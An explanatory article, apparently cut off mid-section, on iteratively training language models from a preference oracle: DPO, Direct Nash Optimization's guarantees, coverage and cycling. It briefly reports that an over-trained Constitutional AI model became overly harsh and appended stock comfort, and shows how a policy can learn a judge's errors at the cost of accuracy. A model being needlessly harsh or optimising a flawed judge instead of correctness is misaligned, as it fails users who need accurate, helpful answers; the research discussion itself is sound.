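# Iterative self-improvement of language models from a preference oracle: guarantees and the limits of AI feedback

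## What is a preference oracle, and how does training query one?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason carefully or decline harmful requests. In much of post-training, the model writes several answers to the same request, a judge picks the better of two, and an update makes the picked answer more probable and the other less so. The cycle can then start again from the updated model. At first people did the judging, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Increasingly, the judge is another language model or the model being trained.

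When the judge is a model, such a loop can run for many rounds with hardly any human labour. How much the loop can improve the model depends largely on the information in the judge's answers, so a precise account must start with the judge.

### Policy and oracle

Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π. Given a prompt x (the user's request, with any earlier conversation), the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Sampling means drawing from this distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The method requires this variety because a judge needs different responses to compare.

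A preference oracle is anything that can answer, for a prompt x and two responses y and y', which response is better. Its answers may vary from one asking to the next, so the theory describes it by a probability, P(y beats y' | x). One of the two has to win, which gives the identity

P(y beats y' | x) + P(y' beats y | x) = 1.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines a query to the oracle as a coin flip that comes up "y" with this probability. A single query therefore yields at most one bit and gives no reason for the preference. The theory in *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes access to the probability itself. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues call that unrealistic for a working system, and their practical algorithm estimates the probability from samples.

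The win rate of a policy π over another policy π', written P(π beats π'), is the average of P(y beats y' | x) over prompts x, with y drawn from π and y' from π'. By the identity above, any policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself, so 50% is the baseline for every win rate.

### One comparison, from sampling to training pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting record contains the prompt x, the preferred response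 y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, but we can't tell from it whether the rater cared about the right name, the caution or the length.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model can judge the same pair. The judge receives an instruction, optionally a few solved examples, the request with the two responses numbered 1 and 2, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers read the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than a written verdict, and rescale them to sum to one. They then swap the order of the responses, repeat the query and average the two results, because language models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response for its position. In an invented example, if the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.90 when it is second and 0.70 when it is first, its label is 0.80.

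The averaging also makes the judge's preferences satisfy the identity above. A judge that gives 0.6 to whichever response comes first violates it, because each response wins when it comes first, but after averaging both get 0.5.

Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before they read the probabilities. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised agreement with human labels slightly, from 76.1% to 77.5%. The developer can train on the label of 0.80 as it stands (a soft label) or round it, so that the Ramaphosa answer becomes y⁺ and the Zuma answer y⁻.

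A full round repeats this over thousands of prompts and keeps only some of the pairs. Rosset and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from their policy and added one from GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model. GPT-4-Turbo then graded all six together on a six-point scale. A response needed a 5 or 6 to serve as y⁺, and y⁻ had to score at least two points lower, or one point if y⁺ came from the policy. The first pass, over 19,600 prompts, gave about 61,000 pairs, and in half of them GPT-4-Turbo's answer beat one of the policy's. Requiring a margin removes the pairs whose labels are closest to random. In a separate test on a fixed dataset, a model trained on 42,000 wide-margin pairs had a win rate of 11.6% against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 9.6% for a model trained on all 63,000 pairs.

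### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into numbers. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that only the difference between two scores decides how often one response wins:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores, not the scores themselves.

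To estimate the scores, developers usually replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model to minimize the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the labelled pairs. The resulting reward model can score any new response without querying the original oracle again.

Bradley-Terry implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Real preferences can run in a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. To test the effect of this restriction, Ye and colleagues trained two judges from the same starting model and the same data, one that scores each response separately and one that reads both responses together. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test set for judges, the pair-reading judge was right 80.7% of the time against 74.2% with a small base model, and 94.8% against 87.8% with a larger one.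 In the other categories the two differed by less than two points. Ye and colleagues also take it as a bad sign for Bradley-Terry that reward models match human choices only about 70% of the time. That argument is weaker because noise in the labels could account for much of the shortfall. Human raters on a standard summarisation dataset agree with one another only 73–77% of the time, by an estimate that Lee and colleagues quote.

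### Staying near the starting point

Given a score, the obvious next step is to make high-scoring responses more probable. Without a limit, this would put all the probability on the single top-scoring response, and the score comes from a reward model that is reliable only on responses like those it learned from. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting. They measure drift by the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before training:

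KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over all y of π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π₀. If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under π₀, then shifting to 90–10 gives a divergence of 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, so going from 90–10 to even odds gives 0.51. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and small differences add up. Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456 between two chat models of the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it.

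The standard training objective, the KL-regularised objective, asks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

with y drawn from π. The constant β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

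Here π₁ is the best policy, which is a reweighted version of the old policy π₀, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, if one response scores one point higher than the other, its probability rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1, to 88% with β = 0.5, and to over 99.99% with β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability at any β, and a very rare one needs a very large lead in score to become common.

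Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. The older route around this is reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy throughout training and nudges it toward higher scores. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter one, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solve the formula above for the score, and the result is r(x, y) = β log( π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt and Z(x) cancels. Put that difference into Bradley-Terry, and the probability of a preference depends on the two policies alone. A developer can then skip the reward model and fit the policy straight to the labelled pairs, by minimising

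loss = − average of log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

The average is over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the response the oracle preferred and y⁻ the one it rejected. The policy in training is π, and π₀ is the frozen reference. As before, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from π₀, and σ is the sigmoid. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, with β = 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63.

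Each training step pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy's implied scores rank the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate into poor text. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both responses become less probable.

In this formula, the oracle only determines which response gets the plus sign, so a wrong label produces the same kind of update as a right one, but in the opposite direction.

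DPO in its original form uses a dataset labelled once, in advance. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those in the dataset, and a reward model trained only once becomes outdated for the same reason. One way to address this is to train in rounds, as Rosset and colleagues do. Each round samples new responses from the current policy (on-policy data), queries the oracle on them, and trains again with the current policy as the new reference. Another is to query the judge continually during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 and used the probability-weighted average rating as the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model based on the same judge.

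### Who can be the oracle

People are the original oracle. Their labels are slow and expensive to collect, which limits how many a developer can afford. People also disagree, which raises the question of whose preference the labels represent.

A stronger model gives labels quickly and cheaply, but part of any gain may then come from imitating that model. This raises the question of whether the policy can surpass the stronger model or only approach it.

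If the model judges its own responses, the only outside knowledge comes from the developer's instructions for judging. Any improvement must come from something already in the model, such as being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. The model may also overlook the same mistakes when judging that it overlooked when writing.

The remaining possibility is a judge weaker than the model being trained, such as a model from the previous generation. The question is then whether a judge that could not have written the better answer can still identify it often enough to be useful. Developers of the strongest models face both this question and the previous one, since they have no stronger model to use as a judge.

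### The judge and the target

A developer who trains on GPT-4-Turbo's grades uses them as a stand-in for a target preference. This is the preference the developer ultimately wants responses to satisfy, such as people's considered judgement or correctness, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, only approximates it. Three quantities are then easy to confuse: how often a policy wins according to the judge, how often it wins according to the target preference, and how often it is correct.

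A third answer to the South Africa question might be courteous and well organised but name Zuma. A judge with patchy knowledge or a hurried reader might prefer it to a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa", even though it is wrong. Lee and colleagues found a real case where people's preferences diverged from correctness. A summariser trained on human labels stated that the writer of a post was 20 years old, which the post did not say. They found no significant difference between the human-trained and AI-trained summarisers in a blind check of 70 examples, so the case is little evidence about which kind of label is better. It does show that a model trained on human preferences can still confidently invent facts.

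Measuring how far a judge is from its target requires gold labels, which are trusted measurements such as an answer key or careful human ratings. Lee and colleagues used human ratings of summaries as gold labels and found that the largest of three judges from Google's PaLM 2 family agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. They kept only pairs on which the human raters were confident, so agreement on close calls is presumably lower.

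### Where AI labels came from, and who uses them now

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests, without paying people to label harmful text. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles, one of which asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. For each pair of responses, they showed a language model one principle, drawn at random, and asked whether (A) or (B) fitted it better. They used the model's probabilities for the two options as soft labels, which worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness, but still used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

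Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels alone. But the judge's preferences had already begun to diverge from the target. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or ended most of its replies to hostile prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Lee and colleagues directly compared AI and human labels with everything else held fixed, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They had people judge the outcome, so their win rates measure the second quantity above. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the untreated baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each equally often. 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses were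 harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The judge in those runs was far larger than the policy, so some of the gain may have come from the large model's knowledge passing to the small one. When Lee and colleagues used a judge the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained summariser to the baseline 68% of the time. That drop is surprisingly small, given that the smaller judge's agreement with people was about 15 points lower. In the helpful-dialogue task, the same model served as the starting policy and the judge, which rated responses directly, and the trained version beat the baseline 66% of the time.

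AI feedback has since spread well beyond pairwise labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its growth into evaluation and into rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key. Developers' own documents show that several of the arrangements described above are in use. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models. It states that Claude uses the document to rank possible responses and produce other data that can train future versions, so one generation can act as an oracle for the next.

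Two Chinese developers let the model in training judge itself. According to Moonshot's 2025 announcement, Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, using rubrics, on tasks such as writing a research report, while rewards for mathematics and competition coding can be checked by a program. *Kimi K2*, Nain's notes on the model's technical report, adds that the critic ranks responses by comparing them in pairs and was first trained on existing preference data. DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) by dropping separate reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy evaluates responses under a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this design makes scoring robust with only a small set of human annotations. Both systems use self-judgement for tasks without an answer key, where bad judgements are hardest to catch.

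*AudioRSI* (October 2026), a system for reasoning about sound, combines the two kinds of reward on the same task. A copy of the policy compares each sampled chain of reasoning with the others in its group. The average result is one reward, and it estimates the response's win rate against the policy's own output. The system adds this, with equal weight, to a reward for a correct final answer. The answer reward keeps accuracy in the objective, while the comparisons distinguish between chains of reasoning that the answer reward would score equally.

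## How does one round of oracle feedback improve a model?

The exact solution to the KL-regularised objective needs a score for every response, and Bradley-Terry supplies scores only when preferences fit its formula. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, uses win rates as scores instead, so it doesn't require preferences to fit that formula. If a round is carried out exactly, the oracle prefers the new policy's responses to the old one's at least half the time, and more than half the time if the two policies differ at all.

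### Scoring a response against the current policy

Let π₀ now stand for the policy at the start of a round. DNO defines the reward of a response y as its expected win rate against that policy:

r(x, y) = average of P(y beats y' | x), where y' is a sample from π₀.

A response that beats most of what the model currently writes has a reward near 1. The average reward over the model's own responses is exactly one half, because that average is the model's win rate against itself. The reward is well defined even if the oracle's preferences are cyclic, since every response still has a win rate against the model's current responses.

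Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a reason for building on win rates. They prove that win rates are the only measures of a model that respect both the preference within each pair and how often the model produces each response. These include win rates computed after applying any increasing function to the pairwise probabilities.

The ideal next policy is then

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / η ) / Z(x).

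This is DPO's starting formula, with the win rate as the score, the current policy as the reference and η in place of β. Rosset and colleagues took the update, called soft policy iteration, from an earlier algorithm, SPO. It is "soft" because it moves probability toward better responses without putting all of it on the best one. A smaller η makes the update larger.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the current policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The oracle prefers B to A 80% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 70%. The reward of B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.69, where the middle term covers the case in which B meets another copy of itself. With η = 0.2, the whole step looks like this:

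| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Reward | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| exp(reward / 0.2) | 8.58 | 31.50 | 7.03 |
| New probability | 0.283 | 0.624 | 0.093 |

Each entry in the last row is the product of the entries above it in the first and third rows, divided by the sum of these products, 15.15. The new policy's win rate over the old one is its average reward, 0.283 × 0.43 + 0.624 × 0.69 + 0.093 × 0.39, or 58.8%.

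No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these preferences, because the first two probabilities would imply that B beats C 86% of the time, not 70%.

These rewards apply only to this round. Once B is the most common opponent, A's reward drops to 0.32 and C's to 0.35. C now scores above A instead of below it, because C does better against B than A does. DNO therefore recomputes the rewards in every round.

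### Why the ideal step cannot lose

For any policy π, consider the quantity

L(π) = P(π beats π₀) − η × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of π's responses, so L is the KL-regularised objective with win rates as scores. To see that π₁ maximises it, take logarithms in the formula for π₁, which gives r(x, y) = η log( π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + η log Z(x). Put this into L, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

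L(π) = η × (average of log Z(x) over prompts) − η × KL(π ‖ π₁).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π₁ and negative otherwise.

The old policy is itself one of the candidates. It beats itself exactly half the time and its divergence from itself is zero, so L(π₀) = 1/2. The maximum of L can't be lower than that. Hence P(π₁ beats π₀) − η × KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) is at least 1/2, or

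P(π₁ beats π₀) ≥ 1/2 + η × KL(π₁ ‖ π₀).

The guarantee holds because KL divergence is never negative. The two policies are identical only if, for each prompt, all the responses the policy can produce have the same reward, in which case the oracle provides no information for improving the policy.

In the example the divergence is 0.225, so the guaranteed win rate is 50% + 0.2 × 22.5%, or 54.5%, against an actual 58.8%. The shortfall has a simple cause. Average log(π₁/π₀) once over the new policy's responses and once over the old policy's, subtract, and the result is an exact formula:

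P(π₁ beats π₀) = 1/2 + η × [ KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π₁) ].

The guarantee leaves out the second divergence, which is 0.218 here. For moderate steps, the two divergences are similar in size, so the real gain is about twice the guaranteed gain.

The choice of η matters a good deal:

| η | New probability of B | Guaranteed win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 54.5% | 58.8% |
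| 0.1 | 0.86 | 56.9% | 65.4% |

Always answering B beats the old policy 69% of the time, and no policy can do better. As η approaches zero, the actual win rate approaches 69%, but the guaranteed win rate falls back to 50%, because η multiplies a divergence that stays finite.

A simpler way to use the oracle is to sample two responses, ask which is better and train the model to imitate the winner. Zhang and Ranganath calculate that this method ideally gives a win rate over the old policy of 1/2 plus twice the variance of the rewards, or 53.1% in the example. When soft policy iteration takes small steps, its gain is roughly the variance divided by η. Both methods therefore depend on the model's responses differing in quality, and neither can improve a model whose responses are all equally good, however accurate the oracle is.

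The guarantee only compares the new policy with its immediate predecessor. When preferences are cyclic, a policy can beat its predecessor and still lose to an earlier one. It takes a separate argument to show whether repeated rounds approach a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

### Fitting the step to sampled pairs

As in DPO, the incomputable Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so the ideal policy satisfies

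η log[ π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − η log[ π₁(y' | x) / π₀(y' | x) ] = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Over all the responses that π₀ can give, π₁ is the only policy for which this holds on every pair. Training can therefore be a regression, which adjusts the policy until the left side matches the right. DNO passes both sides through the sigmoid function first. For each pair it sets a target z and a prediction q,

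z = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ),

q = σ( η log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − η log[ π(y' | x) / π₀(y' | x) ] ),

and minimises the average of − z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q). This loss, the cross-entropy, is smallest when q equals z.

For the pair B and A in the example, the rewards differ by 0.26 and the target z is 0.565. Training starts from q = 0.5 and raises B relative to A until q reaches z. The ideal policy in the table passes the check because 0.2 × [ log(0.624/0.3) − log(0.283/0.5) ] = 0.26. The target is well below 0.8, even though the oracle prefers B to A 80% of the time, because the reward measures how each response does against the whole policy rather than against the other response in the pair.

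The regression has the same solution whatever mix of responses the pairs come from, as long as every possible response can appear in the mix. A developer can therefore sample a large batch, have it labelled, and train on it, keeping the rewards fixed until the next round. Reinforcement learning has to keep sampling from the policy as it changes. If the rewards also depend on the policy, they must change with it, and Rosset and colleagues attribute the instability of earlier algorithms to this.

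### How many pairs, and from which policy

Training on a finite batch yields a policy π̂ that only approximates π₁. By the second formula for L, π̂ still beats π₀ as long as its divergence from π₁ is smaller than π₀'s.

Theorem 1 of Rosset and colleagues measures the error by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. Between the old and new policies in the example it is 0.32, the amount of probability that moved to B. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the win rate of π̂ over π₀ can fall short of the ideal by no more than this distance. The theorem states that after training on N pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

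average of TV(π̂, π₁)² over prompts ≤ constant × C × R² × log( |Π| / δ ) / N.

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, R limits how far the log-probability of any response can move in one round, and C is the coverage coefficient. The squared error falls as 1/N, so halving the distance itself takes four times as many pairs. The theorem assumes that π₁ is among the policies that training could produce and that the training targets use the exact rewards.

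The proof has two stages. Standard results on regression show that the policy's predictions are close to their targets on average over the sampled pairs. But the policy will be used on its own responses, which may look quite different from the sampled ones. The second stage carries the result over, and C is the price:

C is the mean squared error on pairs with one response from π₁ and one from π̂, divided by the mean squared error on the pairs sampled for training.

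The error on a pair of responses is the difference between their values of log(π₁/π̂). If the training pairs rarely contain the responses that the improved policy would give, the trained policy can fit its data well and still be badly wrong about those responses. Coverage is how much probability the sampled data put on those responses, and a large C means poor coverage.

Suppose the pairs in the example come from the current policy. The step makes B 2.08 times as probable and every other response less probable, so C is at most 2.08², or 4.3, if π̂ is close to π₁. If the pairs instead come from an older model that answered B only 1% of the time, the ratio for B is 62 and C could reach about 3,900. Under the theorem, it would then take 900 times as many pairs to guarantee the same accuracy.

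In theory, on-policy samples help because the ideal policy is a reweighting of π₀, which limits how much one step can change it. Rewards under π₀ average one half, so no response can become more than exp(1/(2η)) times as probable. That limit is 12 when η is 0.2 but 22,000 when η is 0.05, so with a small η the ideal policy can favor responses that rarely appear in samples from π₀. Samples from π₁ would be better, but nobody can draw them directly before training. Rosset and colleagues note that one could approximate them by sampling from π₀ and rejecting most of the weaker responses, but the extra sampling would probably cancel the benefit. DNO also uses on-policy samples as the opponents against which it defines the reward.

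Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, reach a related conclusion for preferences that follow Bradley-Terry. They prove that DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference policy. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model needs only local coverage, which applies the same bound only to policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. The weaker condition is enough because reinforcement learning samples from the policy during training and can limit this divergence. DPO's loss does not depend on the probabilities of responses missing from the dataset, so training can shift probability onto them without raising the loss.

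For a language model, global coverage would require a minimum probability for every possible string of tokens, including gibberish, so the constant would be enormous. DPO on fixed data often works anyway, because the result concerns the worst case and a neural network generalises from the responses it has seen to similar ones. Song and colleagues show that this generalisation can lead DPO to good responses that are not in the dataset.

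Coverage also changes during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each on-policy update moves the policy to a region where it covers the target better, which makes the next batch more informative. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, an exact oracle and a simplified class of policies. A learner restricted to samples from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to reach error ε, where C is the paper's version of the coverage coefficient. On-policy DPO also needs about C pairs to get started. After that, the number it needs grows only as C log(1/ε) plus a term not multiplied by C, so poor coverage mostly increases the data needed in the early rounds.

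However, on-policy sampling can't cover a response that the policy almost never gives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a standard on-policy method stays a fixed distance from the Nash policy until the number of samples approaches exp(1/(4β)), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. At β = 0.01, that is 72 billion samples. The paper's remedy is to sample from a second policy, chosen to produce the responses that the data so far leave most uncertain. The teacher's answer that DNO adds to each batch may serve a similar purpose more crudely, since a stronger model can write responses that the policy rarely would.

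### The practical algorithm

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran follows the outline of the theory but replaces most of its exact quantities. Each round begins with five responses per prompt from the current policy and one from the teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, which also grades all six. Only pairs with a wide margin between their grades are used for training. A filter marks any response full of repeated phrases as bad. Training uses the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference. Each batch also includes some pairs from earlier rounds (at most 30% from the previous round, 15% from the one before, and so on) so that old faults don't return. After the final round, the researchers keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

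The exact win rate is the first thing lost. As written, the algorithm estimates a response's reward as the share of the other five responses that it beats. In the worked example, five comparisons would measure B's reward of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.21, nearly as large as the gap of 0.26 between B and A. The opponents are also not quite the right ones. For a response from the policy, one opponent is the teacher's response and the other four come from a sharpened version of the policy, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's likely tokens even more likely.

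In the experiments, the judge graded responses instead of comparing them in pairs. Grading is cheaper and probably less noisy, but grades always form a consistent order, so they can't represent circular preferences among the six responses, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The main reason for dropping Bradley-Terry was to handle such preferences.

The loss also changes. The DPO loss is DNO's loss with the target z set to 1, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the true z is at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues reduce this mismatch by multiplying both the rewards and η by a constant, which pushes the targets toward 0 or 1 without changing the ideal policy. Multiplying by 10 raises the target for B over A from 0.565 to 0.93. For A over C, whose rewards differ by only 0.04, the target is still 0.60, and treating it as 1 would be a serious distortion. A larger constant would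 fix that but weaken the bound in Theorem 1, which is the theoretical reason for keeping only wide-margin pairs.

Even for those pairs, a target of exactly z = 1 makes the loss keep falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whereas the original loss is smallest at a particular gap fixed by their rewards. With this target, how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Rosset and colleagues trained for at most one pass over each new batch.

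The later *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) avoids estimating rewards by replacing the loss with one that needs only win-or-lose labels on pairs of responses. The new loss is a squared error, and both responses in a pair come from the current policy, so the randomness of individual comparisons averages out over the dataset.

A falling DPO loss doesn't prove that the win rate is rising either. Zhang and Ranganath give examples in which the loss improves but the win rate gets worse. On a fixed dataset, training can rank the recorded responses better while moving probability to bad responses that aren't in the dataset. The mismatch remains even if the pairs always come from the latest policy, because the loss measures how well the policy's implied preferences match the oracle's, not how often its responses win. Zhang and Ranganath recommend using win rate to choose between saved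 versions of a model, much as DNO does with its validation data.

### How close real training comes to the ideal

Zhang and Ranganath also came close to directly testing the one-round guarantee. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and trained a separate model to act as the oracle in both training and evaluation. One of their objectives was exactly L, the win rate over the starting model minus a weighted KL divergence. They optimised it by reinforcement learning at four values of the weight, which corresponds to η. In theory, every win rate should be at least 50% and should rise as the weight falls.

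| Weight on the divergence | Win rate, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Win rate, OpenAssistant data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 0.01 | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.001 | 65.3% | 52.1% |

One run ended up worse than its starting point by the oracle's own measure, and the smallest weight never gave the best result. The oracle can't be the cause here, so the optimisation must be. Across all the variants in the experiment, how well a run had minimised its training loss predicted its win rate much better than the choice of weight did. The experiment shows how far a real round can fall short of what a theorem about exact maximisers guarantees, but it used reinforcement learning rather than DNO's regression, so the size of DNO's shortfall may differ.

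Nan and colleagues found a similar failure with regression. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with INPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. At the default setting, equivalent to η = 0.0075, INPO raised the model's win rate from 34.8% to 53.7%. At an eighth of that value, which makes the step much larger, the win rate fell to 30.2%, below its starting point. The ideal step never produces a policy that loses to its predecessor, at any η. Some of the drop could come from a difference between judges, because a reward model labeled the training data and GPT-4o-mini did the evaluation. But their own method reached 58.3% at the same setting with the same two judges, so a more careful update can evidently take the larger step without such a drop. Their method adds both deliberate exploration and a term that keeps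 the policy near its recent samples, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Whose preference the guarantee concerns

Every step of the proof uses P, the preference of whatever oracle the developer queries, and no step refers to people or to correctness. Kim and colleagues likewise note about their own theorem that, with an inexact oracle, the policy learns the oracle's preferences instead of the true ones.

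In the three-response example, suppose people agree with the judge about C but, unlike the judge, prefer A to B 80% of the time. The update stays the same because it doesn't use people's preferences. The judge still prefers the new policy's response to the old one's 58.8% of the time, but people prefer it only 45.2% of the time. If A is the only correct answer, the policy's accuracy has dropped from 50% to 28%.

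## Where do many rounds lead, and how many queries does it take?

A model can beat its predecessor in every round and still end up where it started. Suppose the oracle always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that always answers C can switch to B, then to A, and then back to C, beating its previous version with a win rate of 100% in each of the three rounds.

Soft policy iteration, the exact update behind DNO, doesn't jump from one response to another, but it falls into the same trap. Give the three responses these cyclic preferences, start from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and update with η = 0.5:

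| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Win rate over previous policy | Win rate over starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 54.9% | 39.4% |

Each of the ten new policies beats the one before it, with win rates between 52% and 58%. But the starting policy beats the tenth 61% of the time.

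### The policy that no other policy beats

A policy that no other policy beats more than half the time is a better target than one that only beats the last version. In the corresponding game, two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the oracle prefers gets the point. A policy that maximises its win rate against its strongest opponent is called a Nash policy because it is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, call it the minimax winner or von Neumann winner. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, even if every response loses to some other response.

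In the cyclic example, the Nash policy gives each response a probability of one third. Any response played against this policy wins a third of the time, ties a third and loses a third, so no opponent does better than 50%. Some response does better than 50% against any other mixture.

The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from this ideal:

gap(π) = max over π' of P(π' beats π) − min over π' of P(π beats π').

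The second term is one minus the first, so the gap is twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. It ranges from 0 for a Nash policy to 1 for a policy, such as always answering A, that some opponent always beats. Some papers report half this number. In the table, the gap rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.71 after ten rounds.

That rise is no accident of the numbers. Let π* be the uniform policy. Every policy draws with it, so the average reward of its responses is one half in every round. Put this into the update formula, and the change in KL(π* ‖ π) over one round comes to

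log Z − 1/(2η),

where Z is the average of exp(r/η) over the old policy's responses. Their average reward is also one half, and the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. The change therefore can't be negative, and an exact round never brings the policy closer to π*. In the table the divergence grows from 0.07 to 0.53. Soft policy iteration belongs to a family of methods called mirror descent. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, note that many such methods can cycle or even behave chaotically in simple games.

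The trap cannot occur if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The top-scoring response beats every other at least half the time, so the Nash policy always gives that response. The gap then depends only on how often that response beats the policy. A higher-scoring response also has a higher win rate against any opponent, so every exact round moves probability toward higher scores.

### Averages that converge

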